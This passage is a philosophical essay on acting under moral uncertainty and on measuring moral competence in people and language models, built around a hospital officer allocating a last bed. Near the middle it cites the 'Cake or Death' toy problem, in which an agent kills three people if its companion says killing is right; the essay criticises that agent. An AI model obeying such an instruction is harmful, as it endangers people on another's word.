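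An agent that settles conflicts by a learned ranking has no doubt left to navigate, so Dargasz was generous in comparing her agent on the bridge to a human being who navigates moral uncertainty under the guidance of sound reasoning. A person who reasons soundly should do more than apply a ranking. Her confidence in each moral view should fit the arguments for it. She should usually be less than certain, since ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people who say they are 98% sure of something are wrong about 30% of the time. She should also consider how bad it would be to act on the wrong view, and if she could easily learn more by thinking longer or asking somebody, she should do that before acting.

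Some of these decisions are easy. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She suspects that animal welfare doesn't matter morally, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so she has no reason to choose the foie gras. The officer's decision is harder because, whichever patient she chose, she would be doing something wrong on one of her views.

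### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues propose that she choose as a careful gambler would, by taking into account both how likely each view is and how much is at stake if it is true. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. A person's credence in a view is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of the scores that the different views give it, weighted by her credence in each:

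EC(option) = C(T₁) × CW₁(option) + C(T₂) × CW₂(option) + …

Here C(T₁) is her credence in the first view and CW₁ is the score that view gives the option. The rule is to choose an option with the highest total.

Suppose the officer has a credence of 0.8 in a "benefit view", on which she should break her promise because Anna would gain much more from the bed, and 0.2 in a "strict view", on which breaking the promise would be a serious betrayal. Keeping the promise scores 0 on both views. Breaking it scores +10 on the benefit view and −100 on the strict view. The expected choiceworthiness of breaking it is therefore (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −100) = 8 − 20 = −12. This is less than 0, so she should give Ben the bed, even though she thinks it 80% likely that this is the wrong choice. People reason the same way when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down.

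MacAskill and colleagues defend the comparison with insurance against the possible objection that a fire is a matter of chance, whereas a moral view is either true or false and always has been. They reply that arithmetical claims are also either true or false and always have been. Someone who has no idea what the thousandth digit of π is could reasonably pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7, even though the digit was never a matter of chance.

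The bigger problem is that nothing in the strict view fixes the score at −100. The view can imply that breaking this promise is, say, twenty times worse than telling a white lie. But if the officer divided all of the view's scores by five, breaking the promise would still be twenty times worse than the lie, and the view would imply the same choices as before. So −20 represents the strict view as well as −100 does. With −20, breaking the promise has an expected choiceworthiness of 8 − 4 = +4, and she should give Anna the bed.

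### Putting two views on one scale

To choose between −100 and −20, the officer needs to compare how bad a betrayal is on the strict view with how bad missing a chance to save Anna is on the benefit view, a problem known as intertheoretic comparison.

Using something two moral views agree on as a common unit can fail, even when the views are closely related. Utilitarians want as much welfare as possible. Prioritarians also care about welfare, but they think a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody worse off. Suppose that a utilitarian values a life by its length in years and a prioritarian by the square root of its length. A drug would give a 16-year-old nine more years. That is worth 9 units to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian, because the square root rises from 4 to 5. If giving her the drug is equally important on both views, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones.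 But if the drug gives nine more years to a 64-year-old, the same method makes one prioritarian unit equal to more than 16 utilitarian ones, and neither theory determines which patient to use.

Other comparisons are easier. Two utilitarians might agree about everything concerning humans and disagree only about whether animals count. It seems natural to assume that saving a human life matters equally on both views, and to compare everything else with that. If the officer's two views differ only about promises, she could set her scale the same way. Then −100 would mean that breaking this promise matters ten times as much on the strict view as giving Anna the bed does on the benefit view. She may well decide that no version of the strict view she takes seriously gives the promise that much weight.

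She might also look for another option. Suppose she is confident that Ben's family would release her from the promise if she explained the situation, but that this would take half an hour, and the delay would be bad for Anna. On the benefit view, the delay reduces the score from 10 to 8. On the strict view, putting pressure on a frightened family is slightly wrong, so asking them scores −2.

| Option | Benefit view (credence 0.8) | Strict view (credence 0.2) | Expected score | Expected score if the strict scale shrinks fivefold | Expected score after variance normalisation |
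|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Anna the bed at once | 10 | −100 | −12 | 4 | 0.46 |
| Give Ben the bed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.97 |
| Ask the family, then give Anna the bed | 8 | −2 | 6 | 6.3 | 0.51 |

Asking the family is like giving drug B, since it comes out best overall although neither view ranks it first. It also makes the problem of scale less pressing, because the officer would have to shrink the strict view's scores about twelvefold before giving Anna the bed at once became the better choice. An agent who knows she is in doubt has a reason to look for options like this, whereas an agent certain of either view does not.

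Scale remains a serious problem when a view the officer finds very unlikely treats a choice as enormously important. If her credence in the strict view were only 0.01, but that view scored breaking the promise at −1,000, the expected score of breaking it would be 9.9 − 10 = −0.1. A view she is 99% sure is false would then stop her from immediately giving Anna the bed. MacAskill and colleagues call this kind of problem "fanaticism" and think their full account can deal with it.

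### Rival rules

The simplest way to avoid comparing scales is to follow the view one thinks most likely. By this rule, called My Favourite Theory, the officer should give Anna the bed at once. But the rule ignores the stakes, and its answer can depend on how she counts her views. Suppose she realises that the benefit view has five versions, which disagree only about a rare kind of case, and that she has a credence of 0.16 in each. The strict view, at 0.2, is now her favourite theory, so by the rule she should give Ben the bed, although she is as confident as ever that Anna should have it.

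Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend My Favourite Theory, would count two versions of a theory as the same if the person choosing were certain never to face a case in which they disagreed. That doesn't help if she might face such a case. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, all of which condemn an option that utilitarianism permits. My Favourite Theory recommends that option, even though she is 98% sure it is wrong.

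Susan could instead choose whichever option is most likely to be right, no matter how many theories support it. This avoids the problem of counting, but it still ignores the stakes. Under this rule, she could never split the drug between the woman and the chimpanzee, because she is certain that splitting it isn't right.

For views that have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation, which they call variance voting. It rescales each view's scores so that every view has the same spread, and then applies the expected-choiceworthiness rule. The benefit view's scores in the table are 10, 0 and 8. Their average is 6, and their standard deviation, a measure of how far they typically lie from the average, is about 4.3. Giving Anna the bed at once is 4 points above the average, so its new score is 4 ÷ 4.3, or about 0.93. On the strict view, the same option's new score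 is about −1.41. The officer then weights these scores by her credences as before and gets (0.8 × 0.93) − (0.2 × 1.41) = 0.46. Asking the family scores slightly higher, at 0.51.

Because the method rescales every view, it makes no difference whether the strict view's original score was −100 or −20. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this gives views held with equal credence equal influence, and does so better than Ted Lockhart's earlier proposal, which gives all views the same highest and lowest scores. They object that Lockhart's method gives too much influence to views that divide actions into the fine and the forbidden. By their calculation, it would require someone with 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism to tell a murderer the truth about where her family was.

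But giving each view an equal say also has a drawback. If the officer can't reach Ben's family and has only two options, variance normalisation turns each view's scores into +1 and −1, so the option favoured by the more probable view always wins. If the promise matters far more on the strict view than the bed does on the benefit view, the method would not reflect that. MacAskill and colleagues use it only where they think there is no fact about how the views compare. They also accept that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the others comes out best.

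Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different solution, the moral parliament. Each view gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, so here the benefit view would have 80 seats out of 100 and the strict view 20. The delegates bargain before they vote. To keep the majority from winning every time, Bostrom suggested that they bargain as if a proposal's chance of passing equaled its share of the votes.

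The benefit view's delegates would then expect an 80% chance of a result worth 10 to them and a 20% chance of one worth 0. That averages 8, the same as they would get from asking the family. The strict view's delegates would expect −80 from a vote but only −2 from asking the family, so they would have good reason to propose asking. The main attraction of the idea is that delegates need only compare results on their own scale. Its weakness is that the outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and there is no agreed set of them.

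### Harman and Weatherson's challenge

Some philosophers think that this search for a rule rests on a mistake. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral doubts usually make no difference to what she should do. She agrees that factual doubts do. Her example is a woman who gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is medicine, although it is really poison. In an objective sense she shouldn't have given it to him. In a subjective sense, which depends on what she believed, she should have, and for that reason she isn't to blame. Harman's main argument can be set out in five steps:

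1. Nobody deserves blame for doing what she subjectively ought to do.
2. If what someone subjectively ought to do depended on her moral beliefs, a person who was certain of a false moral view ought to do what that view requires.
3. She would then deserve no blame for doing it.
4. But being in the grip of a false moral view is no excuse.
5. So what someone subjectively ought to do doesn't depend on her moral beliefs.

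Harman defends Actualism, the view that what a person should do depends on their beliefs about the ordinary facts and on which moral view is actually true. Suppose Barbara has promised to practise at a shooting range but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She shouldn't shoot, and Harman thinks this is because she might kill somebody, not because she might be doing something wrong.

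Harman's most effective example is Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach his daughter too. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, the rule of expected choiceworthiness requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that his daughter could justifiably resent him if he refused, even if she knew he was trying to avoid a moral risk.

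In *Running risks morally* (2014), Weatherson denies that moral recklessness is a wrong. He argues that only a concern for rightness as such, which Smith called a fetish, could motivate a person to avoid it. In *Normative Externalism* (2019), he defends the general view that people should live up to the correct principles, whether or not those principles are their own. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a good person cares both about other people and about acting rightly. They add that Weatherson himself allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly. An officer who worries that she may be betraying Ben's family has a similar concern.

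MacAskill and colleagues also reject the link with blame. On their view, Susan has an excuse for splitting the drug because she did her best to find out what was right, whereas someone who acquired moral views on blind faith would have no excuse. This answers Harman's main argument, but it doesn't help with Bob, who might have listened to the speaker carefully and in good faith.

Sepielli (2017) answers the case of Bob in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*. He thinks that what a person should do under moral doubt depends on the "epistemic probabilities" of the moral views, meaning how probable they really are, not how probable she believes they are. He puts the probability that women have a "proper role" that excludes driving at about zero, so Bob should teach his daughter to drive.

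He then explains why anybody needs a rule for moral doubt. Someone who wants to do what she has most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only choose her best attempt at it. Actualism tells the officer to give Anna the bed if the benefit view is true and to give it to Ben if the strict view is true, but this doesn't help her decide because she doesn't know which view is true. Sepielli suspects that even the critics, faced with a serious moral doubt, would consider how likely each view was and try to take that into account sensibly.

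This defence of the project is convincing, but it concedes something important to Harman. Bob gives the conservative view a 10% chance of being true, so refusing to teach his daughter may look to him like his best try. Sepielli can say that Bob is wrong about this only on the grounds that he has misjudged how plausible a moral view is. Someone with foolish credences cannot handle moral doubt well by following a formula.

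A person could also be unsure which rule for handling moral doubt is correct, then unsure how to handle that second doubt, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues answer that no human is uncertain at infinitely many levels, and that a person can act on the first level at which she has no doubt. They admit this is only a sketch. In practice, the officer has to assign the bed tonight, so will have to stop deliberating at some level.

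### Three officers

Three officers must choose between Anna and Ben. All read the charts accurately, remember the promise, and ignore the suit and the coat. Suppose the benefit view is true.

The first officer always ranks a danger of death above a promise, so she gives Anna the bed at once. The second always uses the opposite ranking and gives it to Ben. The third divides her credence between the two views, 0.8 to 0.2, and asks Ben's family to release her from the promise. A fixed ranking is unlikely to be right everywhere, because a consideration that matters more in one situation may matter less in another. Knoks and Slavkovik make this objection to a learning system that puts its values in a single order. We can set this objection aside by supposing that the first officer's ranking is correct for every case she will meet on this ward.

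The philosophers in this debate were writing about right action and blame, not competence, but their standards give different results for the three:

| Standard | Danger first | Promise first | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harman and Weatherson: she acts on the correct principles | Yes | No | Not quite, since she delays Anna's treatment |
| MacAskill and colleagues: her choice fits her own moral beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
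| Sepielli: she makes the best try, if the views really are 0.8 and 0.2 probable | No | No | Yes |

Fitting one's own beliefs is too weak a standard for competence, because it doesn't distinguish the second officer from the first. MacAskill and colleagues include this standard in internal appraisal, which concerns how well a person's preferences fit her moral beliefs, but they also describe external appraisal, which includes whether those beliefs are true. All three officers might also meet Lazar's standard, since reasonable people disagree about how much weight to give a promise.

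The second officer is a problem for the sufficiency claim. She detects the relevant facts, treats them as reasons, weighs them and acts on the result. If any consistent weighing is enough, she is competent, and so is an officer who thinks a promise to meet a friend for lunch outweighs a patient's life. To exclude them, a defender of the claim has to require that the weights be at least roughly right. Then reliably taking the facts into account is enough only for an agent who already has sound moral views or a sensible way of deciding without them.

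It is harder to say whether the first officer lacks anything. She makes the best choice every time, and doubt would only slow her down. Yet she and the second officer treat their rankings the same way. If she had learned the mistaken ranking, she would have followed it just as confidently, and nothing in her way of thinking would have led her to question it. That alone doesn't make her incompetent, since most good people would have had worse values if they had grown up with worse teachers. The answer depends on whether she can respond to reasons to doubt her ranking. If she has considered why people disagree with her and can explain where they go wrong, her confidence is part of her competence. If she has never noticed that her ranking could be questioned, she is competent on this ward but may make dangerous choices on another.

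Failing to track one's own moral doubt is therefore a defect in an agent who ignores her doubts, or who would have doubts if she thought about the arguments, but not in an agent who has good grounds for certainty. Few people have such grounds in a case like Anna and Ben's, where even experienced physicians disagree about how much an existing commitment counts.

A hospital that had to hire one of the three would probably share the third officer's doubts. On the original scores, it would expect −12 from the first officer's choice, 0 from the second's and 6 from the third's. Harman could object that this calculation assumes the rule she rejects, and that the hospital should hire the first officer because that officer is right. But the hospital doesn't know that the first officer is right. The third officer is the safest choice for an employer in doubt, provided her credences are sensible. If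 she had a credence of 0.2 in the view that poor patients matter less, hedging would make her worse than a colleague who never hedged.

Researchers have tried to give artificial agents something like the third officer's doubt. In their August 2026 paper, Knoks and Slavkovik discuss "Cake or Death", a deliberately simple problem that David Abel and colleagues analysed in 2016. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, but it can ask a companion first. The agent's best policy is to ask, because that brings the highest expected reward. If the companion says killing is right, the agent kills them. Knoks and Slavkovik object that such an agent behaves morally only by accident, because its aim is to maximise expected reward. It also takes its companion's answer as final, which the officer would be unlikely to do if a colleague told her to kill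 a patient. Anthropic takes a less formal approach with its language model Claude. In the model's published constitution, the company writes that it wants Claude to approach moral questions with humility and to keep a calibrated uncertainty across different ethical views. A model could learn to express such doubt without acting on it, so the test is whether it chooses differently when it has more reason to be unsure.

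## How well people meet the standard

The three officers who differed over moral doubt never missed a relevant fact. Real people sometimes do, yet most adults count as morally competent. A defender of the sufficiency claim can argue that an agent with an equally imperfect record should count as competent too. Whether this argument works depends on how far people fall short and on what else makes them competent.

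### Measuring moral competence

In 1964 the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg defined moral competence, roughly, as the capacity to make decisions and judgements based on one's own moral principles and to act on them. *Relation between Social Conservatism* (2017) describes it similarly and separates this capacity from the principles themselves, since someone can have admirable ideals and be bad at applying them to a particular dilemma.

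Kohlberg mostly studied the judging half of his definition. He asked people, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons instead of their verdicts. He sorted the reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment up to universal principles.

James Rest, another American psychologist, thought that good judgement was only one of four things that moral behaviour requires. An officer needs all four if Anna is to get the bed:

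- **Moral sensitivity:** she realises that Anna is turning down the bed because she is afraid of the bill.
- **Moral judgement:** she works out that Anna should have it.
- **Moral motivation:** she cares more about this than about pleasing Ben's family.
- **Moral character:** she goes through with it when the family starts shouting.

Rest's Defining Issues Test focuses on judgement. People read a dilemma and a list of considerations, then rate and rank the considerations by moral importance (University of Alabama, *About the DIT*). The test doesn't rely on how well people can explain themselves, but it gives them considerations they would otherwise have to notice on their own. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) add that theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for questions about institutions, rules and roles, rather than everyday face-to-face dealings. Those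 dealings include most of what happens between an officer and a frightened patient.

The German psychologist Georg Lind designed the Moral Competence Test to measure moral ability separately from moral opinion. It presents two dilemmas. For each one, people say whether they agree with the main character's decision, then rate six arguments for it and six against it from −4 to +4. The six arguments on each side correspond to Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Most people can see merit in arguments for their own side, and the test measures whether they can also recognise a good argument against it.

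A smaller version with three arguments on each side shows how the scoring works. Carla and Dan both think Anna should have the bed. The low-quality arguments are about whether the officer will get into trouble, and the middling ones are about what her colleagues expect. The high-quality ones are that Anna will probably die without the bed and that Ben's family trusted the officer's word.

| Quality of argument | Carla, for Anna | Carla, for Ben | Dan, for Anna | Dan, for Ben |
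|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | −4 | +2 | −4 |
| Middle | +1 | −1 | +3 | −3 |
| High | +4 | +2 | +4 | −2 |

Lind's score is the percentage of the variation in someone's ratings that the quality of the arguments accounts for:

1. Square each rating and add up the results. Carla's total is 42 and Dan's is 58. (This measures the variation because each person's ratings average zero.)
2. Replace each rating with that person's average for arguments of the same quality. Carla's averages are −3, 0 and +3, and Dan's are −1, 0 and +1.
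3. Square and add again. Carla's new total is 36 and Dan's is 4.
4. Divide the new total by the old one. Carla scores 36 ÷ 42, or 86%, and Dan scores 4 ÷ 58, or 7%.

Carla and Dan hold the same opinion, but Dan rates every argument for Ben below every argument for Anna, however good it is. If Carla changed her mind and swapped her two columns, she would still score 86%.

She would also score 86% if she reversed her ratings and consistently preferred the worst arguments, because the score measures how much an argument's quality determines her rating. Lind measures separately which kinds of argument people prefer. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that someone has sound moral views, just as an officer's consistency doesn't make it right to rank any promise above any danger.

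*Moral competence and the democratic way of living* supports the emphasis on ability with a passage from Plato's *Meno*. Socrates argues that if everyone desires the good, one person can be better than another only in the ability to attain it. It is doubtful that everyone does desire the good, because the callous officer seems to lack that desire as well.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

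Another way to test people is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether their verdicts change. Early studies of this kind mostly tested people with no training in philosophy. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes the "expertise defence", the argument that those studies don't show that trained philosophers would do as badly.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgments of the cases by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed.

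A later, larger study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, "Switch", somebody diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it kills one person. In another, "Push", somebody saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

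People who read Switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while those who read it second gave it 4.2, so the order moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24% when Switch came first and 45% when Push came first. Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics were no less affected by the order. The share who rated their two cases equally rose from 26% to 56%, although some of these professors read a version in which the victim falls through a trapdoor.

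Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether wording affected people's choice between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people saved, and 79% chose it when equivalent options were worded in terms of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

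Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took roughly twice as long as the rest, but the order and wording of the cases affected them just as much. Neither familiarity with the cases nor a settled opinion beforehand reduced these effects.

In the participants' defence, they may have been responding to something relevant. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would know what the question meant, and that if Mandel were right, the wording should have had the same effect on the second case as on the first, but it didn't.

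Order effects follow a pattern. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes judgments only about actions that people normally accept, and only straight after a case in which people reject the proposed action. The pattern isn't perfect, since order also made a small difference to Push in the 2015 study, but the effect on Switch was by far the largest. Perhaps reading Push first makes people notice that Switch also involves killing someone. That would be a relevant fact, but a careful reader should notice it whichever case comes first.

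These results show that expert verdicts on hard cases partly depend on morally irrelevant facts, but not that people are unreliable in general. The researchers chose cases on which opinions were likely to shift, and probably no ordering of cases would persuade many philosophers to give the bed to whoever has the better suit.

### Do ethicists behave better?

Kohlberg's definition also requires people to act on their judgements. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments, in five American states, for *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011). They published the study in 2014 as *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*.

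The ethicists had stricter views on some subjects. For example, 60% of them thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the non-philosophers. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the non-philosophers. The ethicists who thought it was bad were less likely to have eaten it at that meal: 27% had, compared with 52% of the ethicists who didn't think it was bad.

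As well as asking the professors about themselves, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent them up to three emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists who received all three answered 1.9 of them on average, and the other two groups answered 1.8 and 1.9. Of the 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had certainly received all three, only 31% answered them all. Some said afterwards that they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised.

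The researchers then gave each professor a point for each of seven kinds of conduct, such as being an organ donor or answering at least half of the emails. The ethicists averaged 4.4 points, the other philosophers 4.3 and the non-philosophers 4.5. In *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, Schoenegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They also found that ethicists behaved no better on the vast majority of issues, though the ethicists in their study held stricter views on vegetarianism and were more likely to practise it.

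The studies undermine the idea that more skill in moral reasoning reliably brings better conduct, at least in everyday matters. In Lazar's terms, people can gain analytical competence without gaining much practical competence. This doesn't make ethicists incompetent. Everyone's score was middling, and two of the seven points were for not eating meat and for belonging to a professional society, which many people don't regard as duties.

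### Verdicts without reasons

People may also reach their verdicts before they have any reasons. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, a brother and sister on holiday decide to sleep together. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret, never do it again and feel closer afterwards. At first 80% of the students said this was wrong. After an interviewer answered their objections by pointing out that nobody had been harmed, 68% still said so, and many could not explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and took it as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions.

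If he is right, many people's stated reasons have little to do with their verdicts. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, reports a later finding by Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund that fits this view. More people became dumbfounded when given a distracting mental task, but their verdicts stayed the same. The task apparently interfered with finding reasons but not with judging.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that the students had a good reason, because they didn't believe the story. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was 25 out of 100.

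The second study imitated Haidt's interviews. Of 28 students, 21 said the siblings had done wrong, and none of them changed their minds when the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Fifteen agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressure to drop the subject of harm, or had thought they were supposed to assume there was none.

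In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason for condemning the siblings. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that harmless acts aren't wrong. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned the siblings. One explained that he had only been describing what society thinks. Two noticed the inconsistency, and one withdrew her verdict while the other gave up the principle that harmless acts aren't wrong. The fourth kept both his verdict and his principles, so only 1 of the 53 students was dumbfounded.

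*Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) replies that endorsing a reason doesn't show that a verdict rests on it. It says people should also be able to state the reason themselves and apply it consistently in other cases. With these stricter checks, dumbfounding reappeared. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues say that half the people Royzman's method excluded should have been kept. They also looked for dumbfounding in China, India and the Middle East and North Africa, and suggest that it occurs with any judgement people have learned by habit without discussing the reasons.

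People can track the facts without being able to explain their verdicts, as Sliwa's example of the kind but inarticulate woman showed. The more serious possibility is that people decide something is wrong and then infer that it must be harmful, so their verdicts don't depend on the harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen. Their third study can't rule it out, because the students gave their verdicts four weeks before they said whether they believed in the harm.

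### The parity argument

A defender of the sufficiency claim could use this evidence as follows:

1. Ordinary adults are morally competent.
2. Ordinary adults track the morally relevant facts imperfectly.
3. So moral competence doesn't require perfect tracking.
4. If ordinary adults are competent, then any agent that tracks these facts at least as well as they do is competent too.
5. So any agent that tracks the morally relevant facts at least as well as ordinary adults do is morally competent.

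The competence of ordinary adults is less obvious than it seems. People treat adults as competent by holding them responsible and letting them run their own lives, but adults don't have to pass a test for this. Even the cruel man who fits Brink and Nelkin's account is competent in this sense. Competence also depends on the task. Most adults can be trusted to keep a promise to a friend, but a hospital would not let a random visitor allocate its beds. The argument is strongest when it compares an agent with adults who are good at the task in question.

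Most of the evidence that people track morally relevant facts imperfectly concerns hard or unusual cases. This affects what it means to track them "at least as well" as people do. Suppose an experienced officer makes 100 decisions, 80 easy and 20 hard. She gets all the easy ones and half of the hard ones right, so she scores 90%. A program gets all the hard ones right but only 70 of the easy ones, and also scores 90%. Its ten mistakes are ones that hardly any adult would make, such as sending a dying patient home because of a misspelled name. To match her competence, the program would have to do at least as well as she does on both kinds of case. A comparison of people and language models that used only famous dilemmas could miss mistakes on easy cases.

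The most doubtful step is the claim that an agent that tracks morally relevant facts as well as people do must be as competent as they are. It assumes that tracking is what makes people competent, but people also do other things that partly make up for their mistakes. Suppose the officer wrongly gives the bed to Ben. She explains herself to Anna's furious brother and spends the rest of her shift trying to find Anna a bed at another hospital. A colleague shows her what she overlooked, and she chooses better the next night. An accuracy score for the original decision would include her mistake but none of what she did afterwards.

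Some psychologists count part of this as moral development. According to *Moral Development*, a person who has made a standard her own can judge by it and justify it to herself and others. A program that made the same mistake as the officer and went straight on to the next patient would get the same score but be less competent than she is.

The defender can reply that learning from criticism, answering to others and repairing mistakes are also behaviors, and that researchers can test for them. An agent learns from criticism if good objections change its later decisions, answers to others if it gives the people affected the reasons that actually produced its decision, and repairs mistakes if it notices the damage and does something about it. An agent that did all this as well as the officer, and chose as well as she does, would be hard to call less competent. Someone could still insist that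 answering to others requires remorse or the possibility of punishment, but that is a further claim about feeling or accountability.

Some of these abilities may already be part of the sufficiency claim, because a mistake creates new morally relevant facts. Anna is now in greater danger, the officer is partly to blame, and Anna's brother is owed an explanation. An agent that reliably took these facts into account would try to repair the damage.

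Learning from criticism is harder to include, because an agent could respond to every fact about its patients and still give promises too much weight forever. It needs to change its weights in response to good objections but not bad ones. The officer should reconsider when a colleague points out that she has misjudged Anna's chances, but not when a family merely shouts. An agent that gives in to everybody fails this test as badly as one that never gives in. People don't always pass it either, so a fair comparison would present the same good and bad objections to people and to the agent.

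## Can language models find the morally relevant facts?

A fair comparison between people and language models has to test whether they notice the morally relevant facts, but most tests of language models don't. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate models' ethical competence. Nearly all the papers used cases with the relevant details already picked out. By their count, only one paper, from 2021, gave models a raw stream of information and had them extract those details themselves.

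Only three of the 69 papers tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information, and only five used anything besides text. About a third examined how models pick out or weigh the relevant features of a case, but a short written case makes those features easier to guess. If a four-sentence description of Anna mentions a form from the clerk, a reader can guess that the form matters because the writer included it.

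### Burying the facts in detail

Kilov and colleagues designed a test that includes noticing. For each case, they ask for five things:

1. the morally relevant features
2. how important each feature is
3. the moral reason each one gives
4. an overall judgement
5. any further information that would help.

Two experiments tested GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the results are now more useful for learning how to test models than for judging what models can do.

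The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. Members of the public answered the same questions as the models, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four of the six did significantly better at identifying the relevant features.

In the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases, removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the public at identifying the morally relevant features, and the other three models did about as well as the public. The estimates imply that raters would have preferred Claude's list of features to the public's about 53% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second. The models did as well as people at giving reasons for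 the features they had listed and at drawing a conclusion from them.

Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. This favours the humans, but it did so in both experiments, so it doesn't easily explain the reversal. A bigger problem is that the new cases both added irrelevant details and were absent from the models' training data, which may have included the old cases. Some of the models' early advantage could therefore have come from memory, in which case they might have done worse on new cases even without the irrelevant details.

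A later study, which Lazar described in July 2026, avoids this problem by using the same cases with and without distractions. His group generated over 4,000 cases, kept 1,000 and asked models to list the morally relevant facts in each. The researchers then added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript or distractions from another team's study. The models' lists stayed much the same. Lazar concludes that the models "see right through the noise", which makes the earlier reversal poor evidence about newer models.

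But this method only compares a model's lists for two versions of the same case. Suppose a model reads the plain version of Anna's case and lists her illness and the promise to Ben's family, but not her fear of the bill. It passes if it gives the same list when the case is full of distractions. The study therefore shows that distractions don't change the models' lists, but not that the lists were right. Lazar acknowledges that the test may not distinguish well enough between models, although one very small model failed completely on the noisy cases.

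### Scoring answers against experts' criteria

To check whether a list of morally relevant facts is right, researchers need an independent standard. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write one for *MoReBench*, which has 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 criteria for judging answers to them. Each scenario has at least 20 criteria, which a second expert reviewed.

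In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan expedition is close to the summit, where the team hopes to collect valuable medical data. Alex, the strongest climber, is showing early signs of altitude sickness. One criterion gives credit for considering that others may also be in danger if even the strongest climber is ill. Another deducts credit for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with his friend Maya.

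Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, excluding zero. An answer earns a positive criterion's weight by meeting it, and the size of a negative criterion's weight by avoiding it:

Score = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sizes of all the weights)

Here is how the formula would work with four invented criteria for the last bed:

| Criterion | Weight | Does answer A do this? | Does answer B do this? |
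|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that Anna will probably die without the bed | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Notes the promise to Ben's family | +2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking the family to release the officer from it | +1 | No | Yes |
| Counts Ben's wealth in his favour | −3 | No | Yes |

Ignoring minus signs, the weights add up to 9. Answer A earns 3 points for noting Anna's danger and 3 for not mentioning Ben's money. Answer B earns 3 + 2 + 1 for the positive criteria and nothing for the criterion about Ben's money. Both score 6 ÷ 9, or 67%, although B counts Ben's wealth in his favor. A blank answer would score 33%, because it doesn't mention his money either.

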